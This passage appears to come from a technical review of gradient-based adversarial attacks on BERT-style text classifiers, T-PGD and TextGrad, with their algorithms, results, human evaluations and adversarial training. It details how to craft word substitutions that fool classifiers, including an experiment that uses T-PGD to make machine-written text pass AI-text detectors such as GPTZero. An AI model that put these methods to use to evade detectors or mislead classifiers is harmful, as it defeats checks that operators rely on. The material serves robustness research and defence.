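BERT is pre-trained with an output layer called the masked-language-model head. It uses the final vector at each position to score every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. Fine-tuning a classifier normally discards this head, but T-PGD restores it to decode vectors from a middle layer of the proxy.

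In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had found that such decoding works, although the head is trained only on final-layer vectors. They ran film-review sentences from SST-2 through several versions of BERT and ALBERT and decoded every layer. For most models, the head recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. It did worse on the larger BERT and on the raw embeddings. For the input "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", decoding layers 8 and 9 returned the exact sentence. Decoding the raw embeddings gave the fragment "trix" in place of "and", and decoding the last layer turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet". Kao and colleagues could not explain why the middle layers decode so well.

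Decoding the embeddings directly would therefore produce garbled text even without a perturbation. T-PGD first passes the perturbed embeddings through several layers. After these layers, the vector at each position also contains information about the other words, so perturbing one embedding can change the word decoded at another position. This should help the new words fit their context, but they can still change the meaning, so the attack also has to filter out antonyms.

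Decoding a later layer gives texts closer to the original but fewer successful attacks. To choose a layer for each dataset, Yuan and colleagues ran a pilot on 100 texts with BERT as the victim. They took the layer with the lowest sentence similarity that was still at least 0.8, which was layer 10 for SST-2, layer 11 for MNLI and layer 7 for AG News.

### The algorithm

Split the proxy into the embedding table $f_0$, the layers up to the decoded one $f_1$, and everything after it $f_2$. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings that solves

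$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_2(f_1(f_0(x) + \delta)),\, y\big).$$

This is the PGD problem for images with embeddings in place of pixels. T-PGD searches for a solution as follows:

1. Replace one random token with the mask symbol, look up the embeddings, and start $\delta$ as a little random noise.
2. Add $\delta$ to the embeddings and run them through $f_1$ to get the hidden vectors $h$.
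3. Decode $h$ into a text with the masked-language-model head.
4. Measure the text's similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Go on to step 5 only if the text is new and more similar than every text already sent to the victim. Otherwise go to step 6.
5. Send the text to the victim. Stop if the label is wrong, the similarity is above a threshold and the text contains no antonym of an original word, according to the lexical database WordNet.
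6. Run $h$ through $f_2$, compute the gradient, update $\delta$ and return to step 2.

If the search reaches its maximum number of steps, it restarts with new noise. The mask in step 1 leaves a gap for the head to fill, which makes the candidate texts more varied. Without the mask, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell from 97.00% to 92.20%.

The update in step 6 is

$$g = \nabla_{\delta_{i-1}} L(f_2(h_i), y), \qquad \delta_i = \text{Proj}_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \varepsilon}\left(\delta_{i-1} + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_F}\right).$$

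The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries across the whole text. Each update to $\delta$ therefore has length $\alpha$ before the projection, and most of that change goes to tokens with large gradients, whereas image PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. The formula does not limit how many tokens may change, but in practice many stay the same because a slightly moved vector still decodes to its original word.

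The loss $L$ has two parts:

$$L = L_1 + \beta L_2.$$

$L_1$ is the proxy's classification loss, and $L_2$ is the reconstruction loss, the cross-entropy of recovering the original tokens from the decoder. The attack tries to increase $L$, so $\beta$ must be negative to keep the reconstruction loss low. If $\beta$ is −0.5, a move that raises $L_1$ by 0.4 and $L_2$ by 1.0 lowers $L$ by 0.1, while a move that raises them by 0.3 and 0.2 increases $L$ by 0.2. The attack therefore favors the second move, even though it misleads the proxy less.

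### A projection that starts over

The Proj operator in the update re-initialises $\delta$ when it leaves the ball, whereas ordinary projection would shorten it to fit. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the norm of $\delta$ has grown to 1.3, ordinary projection divides $\delta$ by 1.3 and keeps its direction. This lets an image attack keep searching along the edge of the ball, where the loss is often highest, while T-PGD discards its current direction and tries another. T-PGD therefore resembles a series of short gradient searches with random restarts more than it resembles standard PGD.

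It is also unclear what the ball limits. In the published pseudocode, each step adds the current $\delta$ to embeddings that already contain all the earlier ones. Suppose the gradient always points the same way and the starting noise is negligible. After ten updates, $\delta$ has length $10\alpha$, but the embeddings have moved by $(1 + 2 + \dots + 10)\alpha = 55\alpha$ once it is added. The radius then limits the size of each move, not the total distance from the original embeddings, which contradicts the optimisation problem above. If the code follows the pseudocode, the attack relies mainly on the similarity threshold and the reconstruction loss to keep the text close to the original.

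Step 4 raises a similar doubt. Each text sent to the victim must be more similar to the original than all the texts before it. If 2,000 different similarity scores came in random order, only about eight would be expected to set a new high. Yet the attack on XLNet, a transformer that reads context on both sides as BERT does, took 211 queries per text on average. Either similarity rose very steadily during the search, or the code queried the victim more often than the pseudocode allows.

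### Why the search stays away from real words

When a decoded text fails to fool the victim, T-PGD continues the search from the perturbed vectors rather than from the decoded words. The block-sparse attack normally continues from the projected tokens, unless it has already visited that text.

Yuan and colleagues explain their choice with an example in which a token $a$ has two possible replacements, $b$ and $c$. The first gradient points roughly towards $b$. HotFlip, which picks a word from this one gradient, would jump to $b$. T-PGD takes a small step, which still decodes to $a$, and computes a new gradient there. The direction changes slightly with each step, and the path eventually enters the region that decodes to $c$, the better replacement. If T-PGD returned to the embedding of $a$ after the first step, it would repeat that step endlessly, a loop that the block-sparse attack also has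 to avoid.

The proxy's gradient is computed at vectors that match no text, but the victim receives the decoded words, so discretisation can still undo the attack. T-PGD therefore tests the decoded texts on the victim, which makes its success depend on queries as well as gradients.

### Results on four classifiers

Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified test texts from each dataset and attacked BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, always using a fine-tuned BERT as the proxy. The table compares T-PGD with BERT-Attack, which had access to the victims' confidence scores. The perplexity columns show the average increase over the original texts.

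| Dataset | Victim | T-PGD success | Similarity | Perplexity rise | BERT-Attack success | Similarity | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 97.00% | 0.92 | 344 | 90.36% | 0.81 | 379 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 94.75% | 0.89 | 303 | 93.53% | 0.88 | 388 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 93.59% | 0.90 | 291 | 92.43% | 0.79 | 348 |
| SST-2 | XLNet | 97.29% | 0.91 | 335 | 97.26% | 0.84 | 384 |
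| MNLI | BERT | 93.96% | 0.92 | 297 | 87.68% | 0.87 | 484 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 94.55% | 0.91 | 262 | 91.26% | 0.89 | 604 |
| MNLI | ALBERT | 94.65% | 0.93 | 260 | 89.65% | 0.89 | 456 |
| MNLI | XLNet | 93.63% | 0.90 | 504 | 82.10% | 0.79 | 10,957 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.47% | 0.75 | 625 | 81.25% | 0.84 | 431 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 99.30% | 0.87 | 285 | 82.58% | 0.85 | 308 |
| AG News | ALBERT | 99.24% | 0.87 | 261 | 91.28% | 0.81 | 290 |
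| AG News | XLNet | 94.05% | 0.89 | 277 | 91.50% | 0.86 | 241 |

T-PGD had the highest success rate in all 12 cases. The attacks it outperformed include TextFooler, GBDA and two others. GBDA had a success rate of 57.19% against BERT on SST-2. Some of T-PGD's leads are too small to mean much, since each figure comes from a single run. Against XLNet on SST-2, it led BERT-Attack by 0.03 percentage points, which is less than one text in 1,000.

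T-PGD's weakest result is against BERT on AG News. It succeeded on 94.47% of the texts, 13 points more than BERT-Attack, but its perplexity increase of 625 was the largest of the six attacks, and its similarity of 0.75 was below the 0.8 minimum used to choose the layer in the pilot. Its higher success rate could therefore come from changing the texts more, not from a better search. With the same type of proxy and RoBERTa as the victim, the similarity was 0.87 and the perplexity increase 285, and the paper does not explain the difference. The result for BERT also contradicts the paper's claim that T-PGD produces the lowest perplexity on MNLI and AG News, whose texts are longer than those of SST-2.

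T-PGD also appears to improve the grammar of MNLI texts. For three of the four victim models, an automatic checker found about one fewer error per text after the attack. The missing error may be the space before the full stop in the original texts, which decoding sometimes removes in the published examples.

Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD changed fewer words than BERT-Attack (14.84% versus 23.83%) but needed more queries per text (211 versus 67). When Yuan and colleagues cut the maximum number of steps to 500, T-PGD needed 90 queries and its success rate dropped to 89.27%.

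### Noise without gradients

To measure how much the gradient contributes, Yuan and colleagues replaced the perturbations with random noise of the same mean and variance. On SST-2, the noise still fooled BERT on 47.48% of texts, RoBERTa on 56.59%, ALBERT on 51.36% and XLNet on 49.94%.

An attacker who perturbs the embeddings at random, decodes them and repeatedly queries the victim can therefore reach about half of the headline success rate of 97.00%. The gradient accounts for the other half and also improves the quality of the text, since similarity in attacks on BERT was 0.79 with noise and 0.92 with gradients. It raised the success rate most against BERT, by 49.5 points, and least against RoBERTa, by 38.2. A test that counts only successes can't separate the gradient's contribution from what the decoder and repeated queries achieve without it.

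### Success bought with worse text

Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the reconstruction loss. This raised the success rate on SST-2 to 100% against BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and to 99.42% against XLNet, but made the texts worse. Against BERT, similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79, the increase in perplexity grew from 344 to 876, and the number of added grammar errors per text rose from 0.62 to 1.45.

A success rate near 100% is thus possible if worse text is acceptable, and the 97.00% reflects the value chosen for $\beta$ as much as any weakness in BERT. Making $\beta$ more negative first lowered the success rate and raised similarity, as expected, but beyond a certain point both fell. Attacks would be easier to compare if papers reported success rates at several levels of similarity rather than at a single setting.

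Even with the reconstruction loss, some of the published successful adversarial examples are poor sentences. "The movie bounces all over the map" became "the movie bounce & all over & map", and in a news item about iTunes, "ipod owners can download" became "dar norman can reach". Others are convincing. In one MNLI pair, T-PGD only replaced the final full stop with an inverted exclamation mark, and XLNet's prediction changed.

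### What readers made of the altered texts

Yuan and colleagues mixed 100 original SST-2 sentences with 100 from T-PGD and 100 from BERT-Attack, and asked three people to label them all and rate their grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

| Texts | Readers' accuracy | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | 3.41 |

SST-2 has two labels, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers did no better than that on BERT-Attack's altered SST-2 sentences, although readers in the original 2020 test labeled 85% of its altered IMDB reviews correctly. SST-2 sentences average 16.5 words, which leaves little context to compensate for a changed word.

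T-PGD's 68% is a clear improvement, but it still leaves many of its successes in doubt, because the original label may no longer apply. For a rough estimate of the real errors, suppose that readers label a clear sentence correctly 92% of the time, as they did with the originals. If each altered sentence either kept its sentiment or reversed it, an accuracy of 68% implies that about 71% kept it. If the damaged sentences were instead unclear and the readers guessed, only about 43% stayed clear. Multiplying these shares by the 97.00% success rate gives a rate of real errors between about 42% and 69%.

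The range is loose because, with 100 sentences, the 68% could easily be off by five points in either direction, and the true mixture probably contains both reversed and unclear sentences. But the automatic similarity score of 0.92 does not reflect the problem.

### BERT attacking BERT

The 97.00% comes from a test in which the proxy and the victim are both BERT models trained on SST-2. They have the same architecture and tokeniser and presumably started from the same pre-trained weights, so a perturbation that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

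A different group, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), measured how much such similarities matter in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 text classifiers, built adversarial examples against each and tried them on the others. Differences in tokenisation reduced transfer the most, followed by differences in architecture. On AG News, examples from one of their attacks transferred between BERT-style classifiers 39.6% of the time. Examples built on convolutional networks fooled BERT-style classifiers only 16.9% of the time.

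The T-PGD tests on RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet are harder in this respect, since those models split text into tokens differently from BERT. The success rates are almost as high, but the attacker could check each candidate on the victim. In a separate experiment without these checks, the researchers used T-PGD to build adversarial texts against BERT on SST-2, then tried the finished texts on RoBERTa. The texts fooled RoBERTa 45.29% of the time, compared with 94.75% when the attacker could query it during the search. Random noise with queries succeeded 56.59% of the time, more often than the gradient-guided texts built without queries.

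In this experiment, BERT-Attack's texts fooled RoBERTa 11.02% of the time and TextFooler's 18.00%, so T-PGD's texts transfer well by comparison. PSO, a search method that uses no gradients, reached 44.73%, practically the same as T-PGD's rate.

The researchers also trained the proxy on different data from the victim's. T-PGD fooled the SST-2 victim on 93.30% of texts with a proxy trained on IMDB reviews, and on 96.40% with one trained on Amazon reviews, so an attacker doesn't need the victim's training data. However, the proxy and victim were both BERT, and all three datasets consist of reviews labelled by sentiment. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a victim without pre-training.

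### Later tests on detectors of machine-written text

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used T-PGD to try to make machine-written text pass as human to classifiers that detect text written by language models. The main target was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The texts in the dataset averaged 623 tokens, far longer than the short texts in the 2023 tests.

This time BERT-Attack did better, fooling the detector on 71.49% of texts against 49.90% for T-PGD. T-PGD also changed more of the tokens (38.01% against 5.79%), and its texts were less similar to the originals (0.82 against 0.94). On GPTZero, a commercial detector, with at most 200 queries per text, T-PGD succeeded 42% of the time and three other attacks between 63% and 82%. T-PGD needs a suitable layer and $\beta$ for each dataset, and researchers who compare it with their own method may not tune it as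 well as its inventors did. Still, its earlier lead over BERT-Attack evidently doesn't carry over to every task. T-PGD compared better when the attacker could not query the detector at all, fooling XLM-RoBERTa on 62.40% of texts, more than any other method except the researchers' own.

That method, GREATER-A, also perturbs a proxy's embeddings and decodes them with a language-model head. Unlike T-PGD, it perturbs only the tokens that matter most to the proxy's prediction, takes a single gradient step, and then undoes every substitution the attack doesn't need. It succeeded on 96.58% of texts with 7.26% of the tokens changed and 63 queries. When the researchers masked the important tokens instead of perturbing them, the success rate was 96.38%, but the attack needed 304 queries. When they perturbed randomly chosen tokens instead, the success rate fell to 75.77%. The choice of tokens therefore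 matters more to this attack's success than the direction of the perturbation, which mainly reduces the number of queries.

Both groups also trained classifiers on adversarial texts. In the 2023 tests, adding T-PGD's texts to BERT's training data reduced T-PGD's success rate on SST-2 from 92.22% to 83.78% and raised accuracy on ordinary texts slightly, to 90.48%. (The starting rate was 97.00% in the main test, so the figure can vary by several points between experiments.) TextFooler's success rate against the retrained classifier rose by about a point. Li and colleagues trained the XLM-RoBERTa detector and GREATER-A together, so that the detector was continually trained on new attacks, and T-PGD's success rate against it fell from 49.90% to 5.61%.

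## Optimising which words to change and what to change them to: TextGrad

T-PGD perturbs the embeddings, and decoding then determines which words change. The attack in *TextGrad* optimises the choice of words directly. It gives every word a weight for whether to replace it and every candidate replacement a weight of its own, then adjusts both by projected gradient descent. It is the closest counterpart of image PGD among attacks on BERT-style classifiers, because it follows each gradient step with an exact projection onto a convex set. The paper appeared in December 2022, and ICLR accepted it as a poster for 2023. (A tool of the same name, which Stanford HAI presents, is unrelated. It uses written feedback from a language model to improve answers and code.)

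### Weights for places and weights for words

For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, a masked language model first proposes $m$ candidates $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$ for each position $i$. As in BERT-Attack, the model processes the text unmasked. The attack discards candidates that are known antonyms, very common words or word fragments, and replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

The site variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack replaces token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The replacement variable $u_{ij}$ is 1 for the candidate it uses and 0 for the others. The altered text is then

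$$x_i^{\text{adv}} = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{ij}\, s_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i z_i \leq k, \qquad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1,$$

where $k$ is the attack budget. Hou and colleagues write this with token numbers, which works only while every variable is exactly 0 or 1. To get a useful gradient, the attacker has to put the tokens' embeddings in place of their numbers.

The original word could instead have been one more entry in the candidate list. Giving the decision to replace a word its own variable turns the budget into a limit on the sum of $L$ numbers, and projecting onto such a limit is easy. The relaxed variables $\tilde z$ and $\tilde u$ may take any value from 0 to 1, within two convex sets:

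$$\mathcal{C}_1 = \Big\{\tilde z \in [0,1]^L : \sum_i \tilde z_i \leq k\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_2 = \Big\{\tilde u_i \in [0,1]^m : \sum_j \tilde u_{ij} = 1\Big\}.$$

$\mathcal{C}_2$ is the simplex, so its projection is the one described earlier. To project onto $\mathcal{C}_1$, the attacker clips each entry to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped entries add up to more than $k$, the attacker instead subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every original entry before clipping, and picks $\mu$ so that the total after clipping is exactly $k$.

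### A loss that switches off

TextGrad minimises a margin loss, which compares the victim's logits $Z$:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \max\Big\{Z_{t_0}(x^{\text{adv}}) - \max_{i \neq t_0} Z_i(x^{\text{adv}}),\; 0\Big\}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the label that the victim gave the original text. The margin loss is the amount by which that label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the label no longer leads. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the label has changed, so it favours further damage to a text that already fools the victim. The margin loss has no gradient at that point, so further updates can focus on fluency.

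A second term measures fluency:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\big(\ell_{\text{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{mlm}}(x_i)\big).$$

The masked language model's loss $\ell_{\text{mlm}}$ is high for a word that fits its context badly. If the loss is 4.0 for "clumsy" and 4.6 for "awkward", replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" adds 0.6 to the term. The term scores each candidate as if it were the only change, so it can't detect when two replacements each suit the original sentence but clash with each other.

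### Gradients from sampled texts

Hou and colleagues treat the relaxed weights as probabilities, because feeding them straight into BERT would bring back the problem of discretisation. At every step they draw 20 texts, replacing token $i$ with probability $\tilde z_i$ and picking candidate $j$ with probability $\tilde u_{ij}$. They run the victim on these texts, which contain only real words, and average the gradients.

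A random draw has no derivative, so the attack computes each gradient at the sampled text as though $z$ and $u$ could move continuously from there. (This resembles a standard device called the straight-through estimator, which ignores a non-differentiable step when it passes gradients back.) Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and write $e(\cdot)$ for a token's embedding. If the sample has drawn candidate $j$ for that position, the formula for the altered text gives

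$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = g_i \cdot \big(e(s_{ij}) - e(x_i)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_{ij}} = z_i \; g_i \cdot e(s_{ij}).$$

The expression for $z_i$ is HotFlip's score. HotFlip computes it at one text, whereas TextGrad averages it over 20 texts in which different combinations of the other words have changed. That average gives the attack some information about how replacements work together, which a greedy search lacks. The exact derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\tilde z_i$ is the average loss when word $i$ is replaced minus the average loss when it isn't, but TextGrad only estimates this difference from the slope of the loss. Because the other derivative has a factor of $z_i$, a sampled text only provides information about replacements for the words that have been changed in it.

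The update is then ordinary PGD:

$$\tilde z \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{C}_1}(\tilde z - \eta\, g_z), \qquad \tilde u \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{C}_2}(\tilde u - \eta\, g_u),$$

where $g_z$ and $g_u$ are the averaged gradients, scaled to length 1. The step size $\eta$ is 0.8, and a run has 20 steps.

### One iteration on five words

For example, the negative sentence "Clumsy dialogue ruins strong acting" has two candidates per word. A budget of 25% allows one change, so $k = 1$. Every word starts with a site weight of 0.2, and every candidate starts with a weight of 0.5.

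One of the sampled texts might be "Awkward dialogue ruins strong acting". Suppose the victim gives it a logit of 0.4 for negative and 0.7 for positive. The margin is −0.3, so the attack loss is 0 and this sample contributes only a fluency gradient. Another sample might be "Clumsy dialogue hurts strong acting", with logits of 1.2 and 0.1. Its loss is 1.1, and its gradient favours changes that would reduce the margin. Suppose the 20 samples together give the site gradient in this table.

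| Word | Candidates | Site weight | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | awkward, crude | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| dialogue | conversation, script | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| ruins | hurts, damages | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| strong | solid, powerful | 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0 |
| acting | performances, playing | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 |

Each step subtracts 0.8 times the gradient. The clipped weights add up to 1.68, over the budget of 1. Subtracting $\mu = 0.22$ from every entry and clipping again leaves 0.62 and 0.38, which add up to 1.

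The candidate weights change at the same time. If the gradient for "awkward" and "crude" is (−0.7, 0.3), the step moves their weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.06, 0.26). The simplex projection subtracts 0.16 from both, which gives (0.90, 0.10). Before the first iteration, the probability of drawing the successful text, in which "awkward" is the only change, was 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. After it, the probability is 0.62 × 0.90 × 0.62, or about 35%.

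$\mathcal{C}_1$ limits only the expected number of replacements, so a single sample can exceed the budget. With the starting weights in the example, 26% of the samples would do so by changing two or more words. The published equations don't prevent this, so if the budgets in the results are exact, the code has to reject or repair such texts.

After the last step, the attack draws 20 more texts and tests them on the victim model. It keeps the successful text with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it restarts from different weights, up to ten times. Hou and colleagues report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. One run needs gradients for 400 sampled texts, but an attack on an SST-2 sentence took 3.65 seconds on average, compared with 1.69 seconds for BERT-Attack and 11.44 seconds for GBDA, which searches the whole vocabulary.

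### Success rates on ordinary classifiers

Hou and colleagues attacked BERT, a large version of RoBERTa and the largest ALBERT on five datasets. Two of these, RTE and QNLI, consist of text pairs like those of MNLI. They compared TextGrad with seven other attacks. One, which they call Greedy, uses TextGrad's candidate lists but ranks the words and replaces them one by one. BAE-R is a black-box attack whose candidates also come from a masked language model. BBA is a black-box attack that uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, to choose which text to try next. The final column shows the strongest attack apart from TextGrad and Greedy.

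| Dataset | Victim | TextGrad | Greedy | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 93.51% | 87.79% | 86.62% (BAE-R) |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 96.45% | 91.12% | 85.92% (BAE-R) |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 93.51% | 88.47% | 85.80% (BAE-R) |
| MNLI | BERT | 94.08% | 88.17% | 93.37% (GBDA) |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 95.44% | 90.43% | 86.78% (BERT-Attack) |
| MNLI | ALBERT | 94.44% | 88.66% | 85.39% (BAE-R) |
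| RTE | BERT | 71.91% | 60.67% | 68.20% (GBDA) |
| RTE | RoBERTa | 83.90% | 78.81% | 74.57% (BERT-Attack) |
| RTE | ALBERT | 87.41% | 82.52% | 81.94% (BAE-R) |
| QNLI | BERT | 70.48% | 67.95% | 63.86% (BERT-Attack) |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 68.00% | 63.74% | 60.86% (BAE-R) |
| QNLI | ALBERT | 72.43% | 62.71% | 64.31% (BERT-Attack) |
| AG News | BERT | 74.51% | 60.35% | 74.70% (BBA) |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 75.19% | 62.35% | 68.79% (BAE-R) |
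| AG News | ALBERT | 85.12% | 73.25% | 72.73% (BAE-R) |

TextGrad has the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cases. The paper claims a lead of at least three points "in nearly all settings", and the lead is that large in 12. The other three cases all have BERT as the victim. In one of them, AG News, BBA's success rate was 0.19 points higher, which contradicts the paper's claim that five iterations of TextGrad are enough to beat the best query-based attack on every dataset. BBA's texts there were also more fluent, with an average perplexity of 147 against 303. GBDA, the strongest of the older attacks on MNLI and RTE, appears only with BERT because its published code doesn't support the other two models. Some of TextGrad's larger leads on RoBERTa and ALBERT may therefore be due to GBDA's absence.

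The attack does well with small budgets. On SST-2 with BERT, it succeeded on 31.56% of texts with a 5% budget, compared with 20.11% for BAE-R, the next best. At 10% the gap was only about three points (56.78% against 53.60%). But 5% of an average SST-2 sentence is less than one word, so the result at that budget depends on how each program rounds the word limit.

The comparison with Greedy is the most informative about TextGrad's optimisation, because both attacks choose from the same candidates. But TextGrad can restart, so part of its advantage may come from extra attempts. Hou and colleagues tested TextGrad on BERT without restarts, and then without restarts or random sampling.

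| Dataset | Full TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.51% | 90.27% | 78.30% | 87.79% |
| MNLI | 94.08% | 91.90% | 85.44% | 88.17% |
| RTE | 71.91% | 67.42% | 58.99% | 60.67% |
| QNLI | 70.48% | 65.26% | 55.05% | 67.95% |
| AG News | 74.51% | 68.87% | 54.23% | 60.35% |

Without restarts, TextGrad's lead over Greedy on SST-2 shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.5, and Greedy does better on QNLI. Greedy does better on all five datasets when sampling is removed. Optimising places and words jointly therefore beats a simple greedy search only when the gradients come from real texts.

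On SST-2 with BERT, TextGrad's texts had a perplexity of 266, the lowest of the eight attacks, compared with 428 for Greedy's. The fluency term probably explains some of this. But TextGrad also picks its final text by perplexity under GPT-2, and Hou and colleagues score all the attacks with a larger model from the same family. Selecting on nearly the same measure as the test gives TextGrad an advantage that the other attacks could easily copy.

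### Hardened classifiers and transfer

The researchers also attacked six versions of BERT that earlier defences had made more robust. On SST-2, TextGrad succeeded at least 89% of the time against each of them. They claim the best success rate "in all settings", but on RTE, GBDA did better against two of the six (81.81% to TextGrad's 80.12%, and 84.18% to 82.58%). This doesn't make GBDA the better attack, because it has no fixed limit on the number of changes, and its texts had average perplexities of 986 and 1,331, compared with 220 and 205 for TextGrad.

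Hou and colleagues' claim that TextGrad transfers better than the other attacks in nearly all cases is less well supported. When they tried texts built against one of the three models on the other two, BAE-R did better than TextGrad in five of the six pairings, mostly by small margins. Averaged over the six, TextGrad succeeded 56.6% of the time and BAE-R 56.3%. Using one model's gradients evidently gave TextGrad little advantage against another model.

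### Readers often agreed with the fooled classifier

To check whether the altered texts kept their labels, Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE-R had succeeded. Four people labelled the 200 altered versions as positive or negative without seeing the original labels. Their answers matched the original label 43.5% of the time for TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of the time for BAE-R's.

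The paper presents this as a slight advantage for TextGrad, but both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The other 56.5% of the answers on TextGrad's texts agreed with the classifier that the attack supposedly fooled. If 43.5% of all TextGrad's successes were valid, its 93.51% success rate would correspond to a rate of real errors of about 41%.

That estimate is rough because, with 100 sentences per attack, 43.5% is not clearly different from 50%, so many of the texts may have been ambiguous rather than reversed. The two attacks also differ by under four points, which is too little to rank them with confidence. The readers saw no unaltered sentences, so the test doesn't show how often they would have disagreed with the labels anyway. In the T-PGD study, readers agreed with the labels of 92% of original SST-2 sentences, which suggests that ordinary disagreement explains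 only a small part of the result.

The antonym filter and the fluency term don't prevent this, since a fluent replacement can easily weaken or reverse an opinion. An optimiser searching for candidates that change the predicted label will tend to find ones that change the meaning.

### Training BERT on the attacks

Adversarial training with perturbed embeddings aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(e(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

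where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. PGD-AT and FreeLB both search for $\delta$ with gradient steps. Hou and colleagues used five steps of size 0.03 for PGD-AT on SST-2 and two of size 0.1 for FreeLB. Following an earlier benchmark, they removed the limit on the length of $\delta$. PGD-AT therefore had no ball to project back onto, and only the number and size of the steps restricted the perturbation.

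TextGrad-AT searches over $z$ and $u$ instead of $\delta$, so the classifier trains on actual altered texts. To save time, the attack runs for only five iterations during training. The researchers tested each classifier against the full attack (20 iterations and up to ten restarts), three other attacks, and AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial texts. The table gives accuracy on SST-2. TRADES is a training objective that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

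| Training method | Unaltered texts | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.14% | 6.04% | 15.98% | 12.63% | 12.47% | 30.55% |
| PGD-AT | 92.31% | 10.15% | 23.72% | 12.52% | 15.49% | 36.80% |
| FreeLB | 93.52% | 7.30% | 26.19% | 14.66% | 18.84% | 27.77% |
| TextFooler texts | 88.16% | 16.03% | 49.70% | 20.81% | 19.82% | 54.86% |
| TextGrad-AT | 80.40% | 50.58% | 33.94% | 27.62% | 41.13% | 53.47% |
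| TextGrad with TRADES | 81.49% | 55.91% | 35.53% | 32.02% | 39.43% | 51.38% |

Training on perturbed embeddings barely affected accuracy on unaltered texts, but it gave little protection against attacks. This agrees with the HotFlip experiment on noisy embeddings. TextGrad-AT raised accuracy under TextGrad's attack from 6.04% to 50.58%, and it also helped against attacks not used in training. It protected better against BERT-Attack and BAE-R than training on TextFooler's texts did.

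Retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 93.14% to 80.40%, nearly tripling the number of mistakes. By these figures, the retrained classifier would be more accurate overall than the original only if an attacker altered more than about 22% of incoming texts with TextGrad.

The human evaluation suggests a possible reason for the loss. Adversarial training uses the original label for each altered text. If an attack turns a negative review into one most people would call positive, the classifier learns from a wrong label. The same problem affects the 50.58%, since some answers counted as correct may match labels that no longer fit the text. The researchers didn't test this explanation, which would require people to check the training texts.

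### Later tests

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ran TextGrad on publicly available classifiers trained by others. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 was 94.04%, close to the original result. TextFooler reached 95.16%, far above the 82.84% that Hou and colleagues had measured. The new test used each attack's default settings instead of giving every attack the same 25% budget, which probably explains much of the difference.

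With BERT as the victim, TextGrad succeeded more often than TextFooler on three of five datasets and less often on the other two. On all five, it took longer and its texts were less similar to the originals. On SST-2, TextGrad's average similarity was 0.75 and its average time was 19.94 seconds, compared with 0.82 and 0.90 seconds for TextFooler.

Results for other attacks vary even more between papers. On AG News, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), which introduced GBDA, reports that the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.28% for GBDA on the same dataset, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 42.09%. So a lead of a few points in one paper is weak evidence that TextGrad is the stronger attack in general.

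Abad Rocamora and colleagues were testing their own method, Charmer, which edits single characters. It finds the positions where an edit affects the loss most, tries every character there and keeps the best result. Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 text it attacked, with about 1.5 character edits per text and a similarity of 0.90. It needs no gradients, although it uses almost the same margin loss as TextGrad.

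They also repeated the adversarial training, using TextGrad with TRADES on five differently initialised BERT models. Accuracy on unaltered SST-2 texts fell from 92.43% to 80.94%, which confirms the loss of accuracy that Hou and colleagues had found. TextFooler's success rate dropped from 95.16% to 71.36%. The success rate of single-character edits rose from 64.02% to 67.34%, and the researchers conclude that the training harms robustness to such edits. This harm is uncertain, because the standard deviation between models was 4.87 points, larger than the 3.32-point increase.

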